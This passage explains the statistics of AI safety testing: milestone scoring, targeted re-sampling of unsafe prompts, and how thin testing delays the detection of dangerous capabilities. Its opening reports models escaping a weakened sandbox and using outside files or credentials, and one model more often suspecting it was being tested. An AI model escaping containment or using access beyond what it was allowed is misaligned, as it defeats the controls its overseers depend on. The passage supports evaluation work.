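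Help Net Security reports that, in a later experiment, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. In most scenarios, a model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Using them is not the same as reaching real systems, so these percentages cannot correct the figure of one in 47,000. But they show that behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test can be common in an environment that makes it easier and often necessary for the task.

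The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. It is harder to say how much of it would carry over to real use, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested.

### Scoring the milestones in a long task

An evaluator with a fixed budget can learn more from a long task by dividing it into *milestones* and running the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what an evaluator can conclude from this method when every run fails. Its example is a 2024 test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each attempted a task with four milestones and failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

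Forty failed attempts at a whole task would put its success rate below 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures divided equally among four milestones give a far lower bound, because the agent has to pass all four. If each milestone's success rate is p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)^40, which again falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. But the chance of passing all four in a row is then only

0.088^4

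or about one in 17,000. Unequal rates that fit the record equally well give a smaller product. The original study, which used a different statistical method, put its upper bound below one in 2,700.

An attacker may let an agent try many times, and then the risk depends on what a failure costs. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of finishing k milestones within B attempts is roughly B × p^k when success is rare. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is roughly

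(Bp)^k / k!

which grows much faster with B. An "attempt" here is one try at one milestone, not at the whole task.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could be allowed, given the Gemini record, while keeping its risk of completing the task below 1%. If each failure triggers a full reset, a formula guarantees that the risk stays below 1% for 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the guarantee holds for only 10 attempts. An agent with an 8.8% success rate at each milestone would have at most a 0.6% chance of completing the task within 100 attempts with full resets, but a 98% chance if it kept its progress.

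The number of test runs needed differs just as much. To keep the risk that an agent finishes four milestones in a million attempts below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. Many real tasks fall between these cases because they save progress at some points. For these tasks, the evaluator should concentrate on the stretches between save points that the agent is still unlikely to complete within its budget, and divide the runs about equally among the milestones in them. Runs on a stretch that the agent will almost certainly complete, given enough attempts, add little information.

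All these guarantees assume that a milestone is never easier in real use than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run. Suppose an agent finds a good approach in 8.8% of runs and then passes every milestone, but passes none in the other runs. Tests from fresh starts would show an 8.8% success rate at each milestone, but the chance of completing the whole task would also be 8.8%, not one in 17,000. The agent might also find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work showing that milestone methods can underestimate success on whole tasks. Some complete runs are therefore still necessary, even if nearly all fail.

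### Extra attempts where failures are likely

For safety tests with thousands of short prompts, another question is which prompts to run more times. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled two small open models, collecting five responses to each of 5,694 prompts and then another 150 to each prompt in a separate run.

When Qwen 2.5 7B was sampled more than five times per prompt, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, but they missed at least half of the prompts that could draw an unsafe response.

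The researchers then tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail in the larger run. They trained a program on the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the first five responses, then had it rank prompts not used in training. Of Qwen's 4,923 apparently safe prompts, 16.0% later failed, but 40.8% of those in the top tenth of the ranking did. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well as the trained program.

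Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses. One false alarm per 1,000 safe responses would explain most of Qwen's 16.0%, but the judge cannot have raised false alarms that often on Gemma's responses, because Gemma's figure was only 3.8%.

The extra attempts could also be spread evenly across all apparently safe prompts. Giving 150 more attempts to each prompt in Qwen's top tenth takes about 74,000 responses, enough for 15 more attempts at every apparently safe prompt. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, 15 attempts have a 26% chance of revealing the failure. The ranking does about equally well, since it selects roughly a quarter of the prompts with hidden failures and 150 attempts expose nearly all of those. For prompts that fail 0.2% of the time, the even spread would find 3% and the ranking nearly 7%, if it ranks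 such rare failures equally well. Targeting therefore helps most with very rare failures, which are also the hardest to learn from because so few appear in the first round.

The ranking can also miss unusual kinds of failure because it favors prompts that resemble those already known to cause failures. Evaluators who use it should keep some attempts for randomly chosen prompts.

### How thin testing delays detection

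Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, gave an early mathematical account of how testing effort affects the time at which evaluators notice a danger. They put all dangerous capabilities on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assumed that a model's true level rises over time. Evaluators know only the highest level that a test has detected, which can be too low but never too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, and the model is already a distance d above a danger threshold, the chance that nobody has noticed is

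e^(−kd)

This has the same form as the chance of a null result, with sensitivity in place of the success rate and distance in place of the number of trials.

In the worked examples, the threshold is at level 5 and the true level rises by one in each period. With k = 2, evaluators almost never miss the crossing, and when they detect it, they are 0.5 periods late on average. With k = 0.5, the average delay is 1.5 periods, and evaluators have an 8% chance of not having detected the crossing by the time the model reaches level 10.

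Evaluators are much more likely to miss the crossing if they test high levels thinly. When sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing it rises to about 9% for evaluators who started with k = 2 and 41% for those who started with k = 0.5. If the threshold is in the thinly tested region, the chance can exceed 80%. Testing only the highest levels is also a poor solution, because it would give evaluators little warning as models approached the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

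The situation they describe, in which tests become scarce just above the level models have reached, is realistic, although their numbers are illustrative and real capabilities do not fit on one scale. Anthropic has retired CyberGym, an earlier cyber test, because its models had come too close to the maximum score, and OpenAI now reports 100% on ExploitBench. More attempts at such tests can show how reliably a model performs tasks it has already mastered. To detect the next dangerous skill, evaluators need harder tasks and enough attempts at them to notice success while it is still rare.
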